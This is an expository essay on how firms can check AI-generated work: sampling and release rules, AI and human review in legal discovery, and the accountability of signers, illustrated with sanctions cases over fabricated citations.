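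If an AI system reads first, the firm has to decide which drafts a person reads next. Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are faulty and the AI reader does as well as OSVerify did in its fairer test. It would flag about 11 drafts, eight of them faulty. Reading only the flagged drafts is quick and feels productive, and it lets a person clear the false alarms, but it won't catch the two faulty drafts that the AI missed among the other 89.

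Readers should usually record their own view before they see the other verdict. If seeing it raised the correlation between their misses from 0 to 0.5, they would jointly miss three times as many faults. Hernström and colleagues report that radiologists in MASAI could see the risk score from the start, but saw the AI's marks on suspicious areas only at the end of their own reading. Hiding the verdict matters most when it comes from a machine, because of automation bias. But the second reader then has to do a full reading, while someone who starts from a list of objections can finish much sooner.

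Separate readings also help a firm estimate how many faults remain. Suppose one reader finds 16 faults and another finds 15, including 12 that the first also found. The second reader has caught 12 of the 16 faults the first found, or 75%. If the second reader caught the same share of all faults, there are 15/0.75, or 20, in total. Together the readers have found 19, so about one remains. The true number is probably higher, because readers tend to miss the same hard faults.

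Readers who disagree should look for a source that settles the question before arguing about it. Where no source exists, they can reasonably follow the procedure in MASAI, in which two radiologists looked at the difficult case again and made a joint decision. A vote among more AI models would be cheaper, but the models may all be wrong for the same reason. If a small firm has nobody else to ask, the person who will sign the work has to decide. That person should at least see both readers' reasons, because knowing only that the readers disagree gives them nothing to check.

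## Checking a sample and releasing the rest

A lawyer with 40 citations should look up every one, because a single invented case can discredit the brief. But suppose an accounting firm has an AI system sort 10,000 of a client's receipts into tax categories. Checking them all at two minutes each would take 333 hours, or about two months of one person's work. Checking 300 would take ten hours.

A sample can replace the full check if four things hold:

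1. There are many similar items. What the firm learns from 300 receipts applies to other receipts, but not to the client's pension contributions.
2. Everyone agrees on what counts as an error. If two accountants would put the same dinner in different categories, the error rate depends on who does the checking.
3. The selection is random. The first 300 receipts may all come from January, before the client opened a second shop.
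4. The loss from any one error is limited. A lunch in the wrong category costs the client a few dollars, while a wrong drug dose can kill someone.

### What a clean sample shows

If the firm checks 300 receipts at random and finds no errors, it can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of finding no errors in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. For other error-free samples, the limit is about 3 divided by the number of items checked. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) cites a 1983 medical article on this problem, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

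An error rate of 1% across 10,000 receipts means 100 errors, and nearly that many could remain even though the sample was clean. If each error costs the client $30, the firm should expect to miss at most about $3,000 of mistakes. Finding them would take another 323 hours, which would be hard to justify.

If the firm finds one error in the 300, the limit rises from 1% to 1.6%. To support the original claim, it would have needed a sample of 473 with only one error. It can't check another 173 receipts after finding the error, because a bad batch would then have two chances to pass. A firm that accepted either a clean 300 or one error in 473 would pass a batch with a 1% error rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Before it starts checking, the firm should choose the sample size and the number of errors it will tolerate.

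The error may also point to others like it. If the system misread the date format on one supplier's receipts, the firm should check everything from that supplier, whatever the overall error rate.

Errors often cluster in hard cases. Suppose 500 of the receipts are handwritten, and the system gets 20% of those wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is 1%, and a random 300 would include only about 15 handwritten receipts, so the firm would have a one-in-twenty chance of finding no errors. It would do better to sample the handwritten receipts separately. If it checked 59 of them and found no errors, it could be 95% confident that their error rate was below 5%. At the true rate of 20%, it would almost certainly find errors.

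Sampling whole groups is risky for a similar reason. If a firm with many clients checks ten receipts from each of 30 clients, it has checked 300 receipts, but one client's receipts may all go wrong together. If errors for the same client have a correlation of 0.5, the formula used earlier for panels of AI judges shows that the 300 receipts provide only about as much information as 55 independent ones. Finding no errors would then support an error rate below 5.3%, rather than below 1%.

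All these figures assume that the person checking catches every error. If the checker misses a fifth of them, the 1% limit becomes 1.25%.

### Software review in litigation

Lawyers have used sampling to check software's decisions for more than a decade. In the American legal process called discovery, each side in a lawsuit can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have to search millions of emails. In technology-assisted review (TAR), lawyers mark some documents as responsive (within the other side's request) or non-responsive. The software learns from these decisions and predicts which of the remaining documents are responsive. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (2012), Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion to approve the method "for use in appropriate cases".

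Recall is the share of responsive documents that a review finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are responsive. Measuring recall requires estimating what the review missed. In an elusion test, a lawyer reads a random sample of the documents the software discarded, and the elusion rate is the share of the sample that is responsive.

An elusion rate is of little use for judging recall unless one also knows how many responsive documents the review found. Suppose software selects 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and 8,000 of those selected are responsive. If 1% of the other 90,000 are also responsive (an elusion rate of 1%), the software has missed 900 documents, so its recall is 8,000/8,900, or 90%. If only 600 of the selected documents were responsive, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of 40%. In a collection where 2% of documents are responsive, software that discarded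 everything would have an elusion rate of only 2%.

The parties in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024) disagreed over whether to use recall or elusion, and over how certain the result should be. According to Sidley, a law firm, the plaintiffs wanted 98% confidence with a margin of two percentage points, and OpenAI wanted 95% with a margin of five. By the usual formula, the plaintiffs' terms would require a sample of about 3,400 documents, and OpenAI's about 385.

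The validation protocol in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) also samples documents that the review found responsive. ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost in re Broiler Chicken* explains that an expert in the case reads a mix of 500 documents that reviewers marked responsive, 500 they marked non-responsive and 2,000 that nobody reviewed. The expert can't tell which group a document came from, so earlier decisions can't influence the expert's judgment. The protocol applies even if people read every document. That seems right, because people miss responsive documents too.

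### Document review with language models

A language model can sort documents by following written instructions, without learning from lawyers' earlier decisions. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (July 2026), LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches, then used Relativity aiR, a generative AI tool, to identify the responsive results. People checked samples from each category. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that the judge treated this like any other review method, without special approval or extra scrutiny.

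The plaintiffs asked for LinkedIn's elusion estimates and error rate. The judge refused because they hadn't identified a specific deficiency and had pointed only to the volume of documents, about 204,000. This is awkward for plaintiffs, since an elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find out whether documents are missing. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says these measures are still an important part of a defensible review. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* notes that courts have been split on how much of the process a party must disclose.

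Parties can settle this by agreement. Six days after *Schulte*, a judge in the same district entered an agreed order in *James v. Cerebras*. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes its terms. Each party must disclose its prompts and test a sample of the documents its AI discards. The sample must be large enough for 95% confidence with a margin of error of two points, which is about 2,400 documents for a large collection. The parties expect an elusion rate of no more than 3%.

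That limit may be too generous. In a case study for the law firm Redgrave, researchers tested aiR and an older machine-learning tool on 45,004 documents from opioid litigation. An expert judged 73 of a random 1,000 documents responsive. AiR found 87.7% of these. The older process, in which contract lawyers also screened the software's selections, found 64.4%. On these figures, the older process missed 26 responsive documents among the about 880 it discarded, an elusion rate of just under 3%. That rate would have met the *Cerebras* limit, even though the process missed over a third of the responsive documents.

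Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, object that the case study compared software alone with software followed by people. They recalculated recall for both tools each way:

| | Software alone | Software, then contract lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| aiR | 88% | 59.5% |
| Older tool | 97.2% | 64% |

The older tool's 97.2% is less impressive than it looks, because the tool had selected about three-quarters of the collection. But aiR's large advantage disappears in a like-for-like comparison. Cormack and Grossman also report that another older method, which they developed, matched aiR after learning from only 2,000 of the contract lawyers' decisions. The data come from a single case.

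They also show that document review poorly meets the condition that everyone agree on what counts as an error. The expert and the contract lawyers agreed on only 32% of the documents that either called responsive. In earlier research, the overlap was only 60% to 81% even when the same expert judged the same documents at different times. A recall of 88% therefore means the software found 88% of what one particular person considered responsive.

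Software may still be the better choice on cost. In *Summer 2026 eDiscovery Pricing Survey puts GenAI review answers in lower per-document price bands* (Robinson, 2026), 18 of the 23 respondents who priced both methods put AI review in a lower price band than on-site review by lawyers. Firms also combine methods. A&O Shearman's *AI In EDiscovery* (2026) describes using a language model to pick out likely documents, which an older learning tool then uses to rank what people should read first.

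### Setting a release rule

Sampling a finished batch shows whether the whole batch is good enough, while a release rule determines which individual items can go out unchecked. The obvious approach is to have a second AI system score each answer and release those with high scores, but someone has to find out which scores are reliable enough to justify skipping the check.

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, propose a method for systems in which one model writes an answer and another scores it from 0 to 1. If the score is too low, the first model revises its answer, up to ten times in their main test. The method works as follows:

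1. The firm sets the highest error rate it will accept among released answers, say 5%, and the risk it will take of approving a rule that exceeds it, say 10%.
2. It runs the system on randomly chosen pilot tasks. For each task it picks a passing score at random from a short list, such as 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00.
3. When an answer reaches that score, an expert grades it as right or wrong by the firm's usual standards.
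4. For each combination of passing score and number of attempts, the firm calculates how likely it would be to see so few errors if the true error rate were 5%. It approves the combination only if this probability is very low.
5. It adopts the approved rule that releases the most answers. Anything that fails to reach the passing score in time goes to a person. If the firm can't approve any rule, everything does.

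Suppose experts grade 100 answers that a rule would release and find one error. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of finding one error or none would be 3.7%. That is low enough to approve the rule at the 10% risk level if it is the only one tested. But with three scores and ten limits on attempts, the firm is testing 30 rules, and a bad one might pass by luck. For rules that allow all ten attempts, the threshold therefore starts at about 1.1%. To meet it, the sample of 100 must contain no errors, which would happen 0.6% of the time if the true error rate were 5%.

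The guarantee is that, with at least 90% probability, the chosen rule's true error rate is no more than 5%. It holds even if the scoring model is poor, because rules pass or fail based on the experts' grades. It doesn't apply to any single answer, or to people's work on the remaining tasks. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends measuring how often those people succeed, or at least stating the assumption.

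Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. After ten attempts, 11% of answers in the main pool were still wrong, so releasing everything would have broken the 5% limit. They repeated the pilot 30 times for each number of grades and tried the chosen rules on 1,000 other questions:

| Method | Answers released | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert grades | 2.5% | 1.2% |
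| 3,000 expert grades | 17.5% | 1.2% |
| 5,000 expert grades | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| No grades; score of at least 0.95 five times running | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| No grades; score of 1.00 three times running | 1.3% | 0% |

The 2.5% is an average over 30 pilots. No rule was approved in 27 of them, and the rule approved in the other three released about a quarter of the answers. With 5,000 grades, that rule was approved in 29 of the 30 pilots. The extra grades didn't improve the system, but they provided enough evidence to use it. On 1,676 especially hard questions, even 800 grades weren't enough to approve any rule at the 5% limit.

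The number of grades needed rises steeply as a rule's error rate approaches the limit. In simulations with a 10% limit, the method needed about 600 grades to work reliably when the target rule's error rate was 5%, and 16,300 when it was 9%. Cho and Sun prove that no way of choosing what to grade can avoid this steep increase in general. A better model therefore saves expert time both because the firm can release more of its answers and because it takes fewer grades to show that their error rate is below the limit.

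The results are somewhat less realistic than they sound. Cho and Sun graded answers with the benchmark's answer key and a revised grading program, then corrected the grades with AI help, so the study doesn't show how consistently accountants would grade. They also excluded 377 questions whose answers they couldn't reliably determine, whereas a firm would still have to handle its difficult clients.

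Five thousand grades also take a lot of expert time. If grading takes 27% as long as doing the task, as review did in OpenAI's GDPval study, the pilot takes as much expert time as doing 1,350 tasks. A rule that releases 24.2% of answers would recover that time after about 5,600 tasks. The pilot is therefore worthwhile for an insurer with 5,000 similar claims a month, but not for a lawyer who writes 50 memos a year.

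### When the model or the work changes

The guarantee depends on both models and their settings staying the same, and on future tasks coming from the same mix as the pilot. If a supplier updates the scoring model and it starts giving more answers a score of 1.00, the system may release more answers, with more errors among them, even though the firm's rule hasn't changed. The new model may well be better, but the firm can't tell that from the old grades. It needs to run a new pilot, or at least have people check every answer until it has tested the new version.

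This could rule out the method for smaller firms. One with 500 tasks a month would take 11 months to recover the cost of the 5,000 grades, and its supplier may well have replaced the model by then. A firm that can choose should keep using a fixed version of the model for as long as possible. Changes to prompts matter too, which is presumably why the *Cerebras* order requires parties to disclose them within three business days.

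A change in the work can have the same effect even if the software stays the same. Suppose a rule releases claims without review, and errors remain in 1% of the routine ones and 15% of the complicated ones. When a tenth of released claims are complicated, the overall error rate is 2.4%, within the 5% limit. If a storm raises that share to 40%, the error rate rises to 6.6%, above the limit.

A sudden change in the share of answers released is a warning sign that is easy to track, but quality can fall even when the share stays steady. The firm should therefore keep grading a random sample of released answers. If a monthly sample of 93 contains no more than one error, the firm can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%.

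### Whether human review can lower quality

Sending more work to people doesn't always make it safer, because reviewers can make right answers wrong. Suppose an AI system gets 970 of 1,000 answers right, and a reviewer corrects half of the 30 errors but wrongly changes 2% of the right answers. That removes 15 errors and adds about 19, leaving the output slightly worse. If the system got only 800 right, the same reviewer would remove 100 errors and add 16. Review of the same quality can therefore become harmful as AI improves.

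In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that where people were better than the AI, the combination beat the better of the two alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. However, *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023, and says that combinations did better at creating content than at making decisions.

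The same researchers have since repeated the study for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. So the earlier result wasn't just a product of old technology.

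It still doesn't show that firms should drop human review. The second comparison uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. The results also varied widely. The comparison is between the combination and whichever side did better, which a firm may not know in advance. The experiments also cover many ways of working with AI, so they don't directly test having someone approve finished output.

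Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of the job, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. A release rule divides work in roughly this way. People may do better on the tasks they receive if they don't see the AI's rejected answer first. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people worked on 122 questions where the AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, seeing them produced no significant gain, and people adopted the wrong answers more often than not.

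Review can lower quality by one measure and raise it by another, as Redgrave's documents show. The contract lawyers' screening cut the older tool's recall from 97% to 64% but raised its precision from roughly 9% to 39%. The side receiving the documents might reasonably prefer the software alone, but the side producing them would not want to hand over ten documents for every relevant one.

### Rare, costly errors

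The strongest reply to the case against review is that average accuracy gives every error the same weight. Suppose the 1,000 answers are payments. Of the AI's 30 errors, 29 cost $50 each and one sends $200,000 to the wrong account. The reviewer corrects half of the small errors, catches the large one, and introduces $50 errors into 19 correct payments. The number of errors rises from 30 to about 34, but the loss falls from about $201,000 to $1,700. Even if the reviewer had a 30% chance of missing the large error, the expected loss would be about $62,000, and the review would still be well worth it.

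Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that combining results on a common scale doesn't make different kinds of gain equivalent for practical decisions. Cho and Sun's 5% limit has the same weakness, because it counts a rounding error the same as a missing zero, though they recommend sending work to people where mistakes could have serious consequences.

Checking a sample does little to catch rare, serious errors. If one payment in a batch of 10,000 is badly wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. To show with 95% confidence that such errors affect fewer than one payment in 10,000, a firm would have to check about 30,000 payments and find no such errors.

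But the reply works only if reviewers can catch the costly errors, and people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *READY or Not* warns that compulsory human oversight can give false assurance when reviewers can't do the check. Someone who approves 1,000 payments a day without seeing the invoices is unlikely to catch a costly error.

It makes more sense to separate the work by how much an error could cost. The firm could check every payment above $10,000 against its invoice and sample the rest. It should sort payments by the amount on the original invoice, because a system that misread $200,000 as $2,000 would otherwise place that error among the payments that are only sampled.

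Sometimes the parties can limit the harm an error does. In litigation, one of the worst mistakes is to hand over a confidential message between lawyer and client, because the other side may argue that this gives up the right to keep it private. Under the *Cerebras* order, producing such a document does not waive that right in that case or any other federal or state proceeding. That makes it safer to release documents nobody has read, though the other side will still know whatever it has seen in them.

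## What the person who signs is answerable for

Even careful checking misses some errors. Under named accountability, an identified person must answer for any harm those errors cause, whatever tools that person used. Lawyers sign briefs, engineers seal drawings and audit partners sign audit reports. None of them can pass this duty to an AI system, which has no licence to lose and no money to pay damages.

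A signature settles in advance who has to check, so that two people don't each assume the other has done it. It also gives clients, courts and regulators a person to question, and it puts at least part of the loss on someone who could have prevented it. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the person who can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. For a brief with 40 citations, that person is usually the lawyer who files it, since the lawyer's two hours of lookups would spare the other side and the court the same work.

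### Lawyers, engineers and auditors

Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing. By presenting it, the lawyer certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing the law. A lawyer can lose the argument without breaking the rule, but in *Park v. Kim* (2024) a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the cases they rely on to confirm that they exist. Some courts now have explicit rules about checking citations. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

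American engineers may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which roughly means their direct control and personal supervision, so reading the finished drawings isn't enough. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. The steel fabricator had replaced single long hanger rods with pairs of shorter ones, which doubled the load on some connections. Nobody at the engineering firm had calculated whether those connections would hold. Jack Gillum, who had sealed the structural drawings, had relied on other people to check such details. Missouri revoked his licence and the project engineer's.

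In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 requires the partner in charge of an audit to sign the report in their own name on behalf of the firm. Under the Act, signing doesn't expose the partner to any civil liability they wouldn't otherwise have. The signature therefore holds the partner accountable mainly through their reputation and the regulator's power to discipline them. In the United States, the firm signs the report, and since 2017 it has had to name the partner in a separate filing.

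| | Lawyer under Rule 11 | Engineer in responsible charge | UK audit partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the signature covers | One filing | Design work under the engineer's control | An opinion on a set of accounts |
| What the signer must have done | Made a reasonable inquiry, including reading the cited cases | Supervised the work personally | Obtained reasonable assurance, partly from samples |
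| Who else usually answers | The law firm | The engineering firm | The audit firm |

The same AI output may therefore need different amounts of checking. An audit partner can reasonably sign after the team has tested 300 of 10,000 receipts, but a lawyer who read only four of 40 cited cases would break Rule 11.

### Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue

In New York, the toy company Flycatcher sued several online sellers for trademark infringement. In June 2025 Steven Feldman, the lawyer for the seller Affable Avenue, asked the court to dismiss the claim. His brief cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla describes how this happened in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* (2026).

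Feldman no longer subscribed to a service that gave him access to Westlaw's cases. He could have used Westlaw or LexisNexis for free at a bar association library, but he said he hadn't had time to go. He said he found cases through Google and then reviewed the brief with AI three times: he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research tool with AI features, used Paxton AI to check the citations, and then, in the judge's paraphrase, "ran it through AI to check again". He admitted that he never fully checked the citations himself.

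He suggested that the AI review had introduced the errors. Failla didn't believe this, but said that even if it were true, he would have broken Rule 11 by submitting cases he hadn't read. He had to read them no matter how many reviews there were. If he couldn't verify a citation, she wrote, he shouldn't have used it.

He also had several chances to correct the errors. Joel MacMull, a lawyer for another defendant, emailed him a list of them two days after the filing and asked him to withdraw the brief. Feldman instead asked MacMull to check a new draft. When the court demanded an explanation, Feldman sent a letter comparing himself to the scribes of ancient Assyria. He attributed a quotation in it to *Mata v. Avianca*, but it came from an article about that case. In August he proposed another brief, which cited a non-existent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. The real *Himmelstein* decision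 he wanted was already in several of the parties' filings, including one of his own.

Failla questioned him under oath and found that he had acted in bad faith. It was enough that he knew false citations were highly probable and avoided finding out, even if he didn't know the cases were fake. On 5 February 2026 she struck out the filings of his client, Affable, and entered default judgment, so Affable lost without a decision on the strength of its defence. The court will set the damages later.

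In October Failla ordered Feldman to pay for MacMull's work. National Law Review (2026) reports that MacMull asked for $43,086.59 and received $38,877.59. (It once describes him as the plaintiff's lawyer, but he represented a co-defendant.) Failla accepted his rate of $575 an hour and cut the fees by 10%, mainly because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. Those figures imply that MacMull worked about 73 hours, including time spent on the fee request. Feldman could have looked up all 60 citations in three hours, at three minutes each.

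Feldman could have avoided the fee award against him, but the default judgment fell on his client, Affable. American courts generally hold clients to what their lawyers do, on the theory that the client chose the lawyer, but Affable could hardly have checked the citations itself. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests that Affable's remedy would presumably be a malpractice suit against Feldman. His limited means, which reduced the fee award, could also make such a suit worth little unless he has insurance.

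### Why similar errors bring different penalties

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, was much more lenient in *Dec v. Mullin* (Brennan, 2026). An immigration lawyer's brief cited two non-existent cases and contained an invented quotation. She denied using AI and said she had presumably copied the passage from another brief, which she couldn't find. The court found her denial plausible. It publicly admonished her but imposed no other penalty, because she had apologised, the errors were few, and they mostly supported a legal standard that nobody disputed.

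The court said its concern was lawyers who fail to check, whatever the future of AI. That seems right, because the signer has the same duty whether a false citation comes from a chatbot, a colleague or an old file, and the court doesn't have to determine the source.

The Seventh Circuit's leniency may have influenced other judges. Konnath (2026), in *Bad AI Citation Sanction Slashed Amid 7th Circ. Guidance*, reports that an Indiana judge imposed $2,000 where a magistrate judge had recommended $7,500, although the article's summary doesn't name the guidance he followed. But a lawyer who avoids a fine may still face discipline. The law firm Ancel Glink (2026) describes another Seventh Circuit case in which the court imposed no sanction on the lawyer who wrote the brief but referred the matter to the Illinois disciplinary commission.

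Courts also disagree about people who sign work that others wrote. A lawyer from another state usually needs a sponsoring local lawyer, who may sign filings after little more than a glance. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, both sides' briefs cited non-existent cases. One local lawyer had discussed the drafts with her colleague but hadn't checked the citations. The other had let his colleague add his signature to earlier filings he hadn't read, and admitted that he should have read them when the court's system notified him. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) reports that the Mississippi judge fined each local lawyer $1,000, removed both from the case and referred them to the bar. The lawyers who wrote the briefs paid $2,500 and $3,500.

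In *Lifetime Well v. IBSpot.com*, the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight misused authorities or inaccurate quotations in a motion that a local lawyer had signed and filed. The judge didn't fine him but made him circulate the decision and his own AI policy to a local bar association, according to eDiscovery Today's *Case Citation Hallucinations Lead to Different Sanctions for Each Lawyer* (2026). Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a magistrate judge in Delaware found three lawyers in breach of professional conduct rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two. The third, the local counsel, said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility anyway.

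All these judges treated the local lawyer as having a duty to check, but they differed on how much to punish one who had little time or did little of the work. The Delaware result may be fair to that lawyer, but if late delivery regularly reduced the penalty, firms would have less reason to send drafts early. It would be better for local lawyers to refuse to sign anything that arrives too late to check, and to ask the court for more time.

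The legal test also differs between courts. In New York's federal courts, a judge who considers sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith before imposing them. The Mississippi judge fined both local lawyers while accepting that they had only been negligent. The same carelessness could lead to a fine in one court but not the other.

In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the English High Court considered who else should be answerable. Sarah Forey, a junior barrister, had put five fictitious cases into a claim for a client of Haringey Law Centre. According to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025), an earlier judge criticised the solicitors for calling these "cosmetic errors". He ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators, but couldn't determine whether the fake cases came from AI. Legal IT Insider's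 *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025) reports that the High Court then had to decide whether to start contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison.

The court considered a second case, in which a solicitor had relied on legal research by his own client. It didn't start contempt proceedings in either case. But New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that the court told heads of barristers' chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties. In future cases, courts can ask whether those leaders did so, which makes it harder for an organisation to blame everything on its most junior member.

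US federal rules also make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' breaches of Rule 11, except in unusual circumstances. State courts have their own rules. *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* (Krebs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Delaware's Chancery Court ordered a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger to pay $2,500 but decided against penalising the firm.

Opposing lawyers have an interest in finding false citations, and some courts expect them to. In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit said that opposing counsel's failure to catch the errors gave it "pause." Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the court didn't create a formal duty to audit an opponent's work. Fee awards like MacMull's make such an audit easier to justify, but only if it uncovers errors and the lawyer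 who filed them can pay.

### Whether penalties deter

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that Charlotin's database of court cases involving AI fabrications held about 712 decisions worldwide in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. By 10 October 2026 the database had grown to 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill.

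Penalties may be working even if the number of recorded fake citations rises. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs researched with AI in one year, and 10% contain fake cases. The next year they file 4,000, and 5% do. The number of bad briefs doubles from 100 to 200 even though the rate halves. Judges and opponents have also become more alert, so they probably catch a larger share. Charlotin warns that he doesn't track all fake citations, and his database can't include those that nobody notices.

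The count does show that penalties haven't eliminated the problem. Pfefferkorn points out in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that it has also persisted despite ethics opinions, training courses and court orders on AI use. To measure deterrence, somebody would have to check random samples of briefs filed before and after courts introduced tougher penalties, and compare them with briefs from courts that didn't.

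Some people weren't deterred. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reports that a federal court fined a lawyer named Rajan $2,500, and then $5,000 for doing the same thing again. In the *LiveVideo* litigation in New York, fabricated citations kept appearing after a $10,000 penalty, a disciplinary referral and an order restricting further filings. National Law Review reports that the judge awarded the defendants $85,056 in June 2026, partly for the fabrications and partly because the motions were repetitive and broke that order. But such cases come to light because the person did it again, while lawyers who started checking after one fine don't appear in a second ruling.

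A small fine is a weak incentive by itself. If a lawyer's time is worth $300 an hour, two hours of lookups cost $600. A lawyer who cared only about avoiding a $2,500 fine would do the lookups only if the chance of being fined for skipping them was above 24%. For an award the size of MacMull's, the threshold would be about 1.5%. Most lawyers also care about their clients, reputation and licence, which probably matter more than the fine.

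### Evidence that accountability improves checking

Laboratory evidence gives some support to named accountability. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with a computer that monitored the instruments. The computer sometimes missed a problem or recommended the wrong action. The researchers told some students they would have to justify their performance afterwards. Students who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer of these problems and followed fewer of the wrong recommendations than students who weren't accountable. Making students answer for their response times or for a separate tracking task didn't have the same benefit.

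That result suggests that how well people check depends on what they have to answer for. A firm that holds its reviewers accountable only for how quickly they clear drafts shouldn't expect better checking. But students in an experiment risk little more than embarrassment, and the study used flight instruments rather than text.

Telling professional pilots that they would be accountable also made no significant difference in an earlier simulator study, which Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998. Pilots who reported feeling accountable, regardless of what they had been told, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. Perhaps professionals already feel responsible, so a reminder adds little. Or conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, in which case the feeling needn't have caused the checking.

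Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999) and found that accountability improves thinking only under certain conditions. It works best when people know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves, don't know what answer the audience wants, and expect to be judged on how they decided rather than on the outcome. Accountability that comes after the decision tends to make people defend what they have already done, much as Feldman did.

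The best-known study of signatures in real work is *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (2013), by Joseph Carcello and Chan Li. They compared British companies' accounts before and after audit partners had to sign in their own names, with companies in other countries as a control group. After the change, unexplained accounting adjustments, which can be a sign of manipulated profits, were smaller, and companies were less likely to narrowly meet an earnings target. Auditors qualified their opinions more often. Audit fees also rose, perhaps because partners did more work or wanted more money for the added risk.

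The change coincided with the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be careful. Comparison with other countries only partly addresses this, because the crisis didn't affect every country in the same way. In later studies, Allen Blay and colleagues (2014) found no clear improvement after the Netherlands introduced a signature requirement, and Lauren Cunningham and colleagues (2019) found little evidence that identifying partners in the United States changed audit quality or fees, although those partners are only named and don't sign.

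None of these studies counted missed errors directly, because researchers can't see most of them. A signature probably improves checking in some settings, but nobody has measured well by how much. A law firm could test this by planting errors, telling a random half of its reviewers before they start that a partner will ask them to explain their checks, and comparing how many errors each half catches.

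### When the signer becomes a scapegoat

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human for the failure of a system that person barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the human operator of an automated system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. They made serious mistakes, but the automation had given them little practice at flying by hand at high altitude and then handed them control when the speed readings failed.

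AI review can create the same problem. Suppose a clinic gives a doctor two hours at the end of the day to sign 60 AI-drafted notes. If checking each note takes five minutes, she can check 24. She signs the other 36 without checking them because the clinic expects it, and if one contains a wrong dose, the clinic can point to her signature. But the clinic chose the software and the number of notes, so it was better able to prevent the error than she was.

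Feldman is a poor example of a moral crumple zone because he worked alone, chose his own tools, and could have left out any case he couldn't find. The local lawyer in Delaware is a better example, since other people wrote the brief and decided when to send it.

Signers need enough time to check, the competence to recognise an error, and the authority to refuse. A doctor without that authority, for example, could find a wrong dose and still have to sign. An organisation that doesn't provide all three should bear the loss itself. One way to test whether it does provide them is to look at how often signers refuse. If audits find that about 5% of drafts are faulty and a signer has approved 500 in a row, the signer is probably either unable or unwilling to reject anything.

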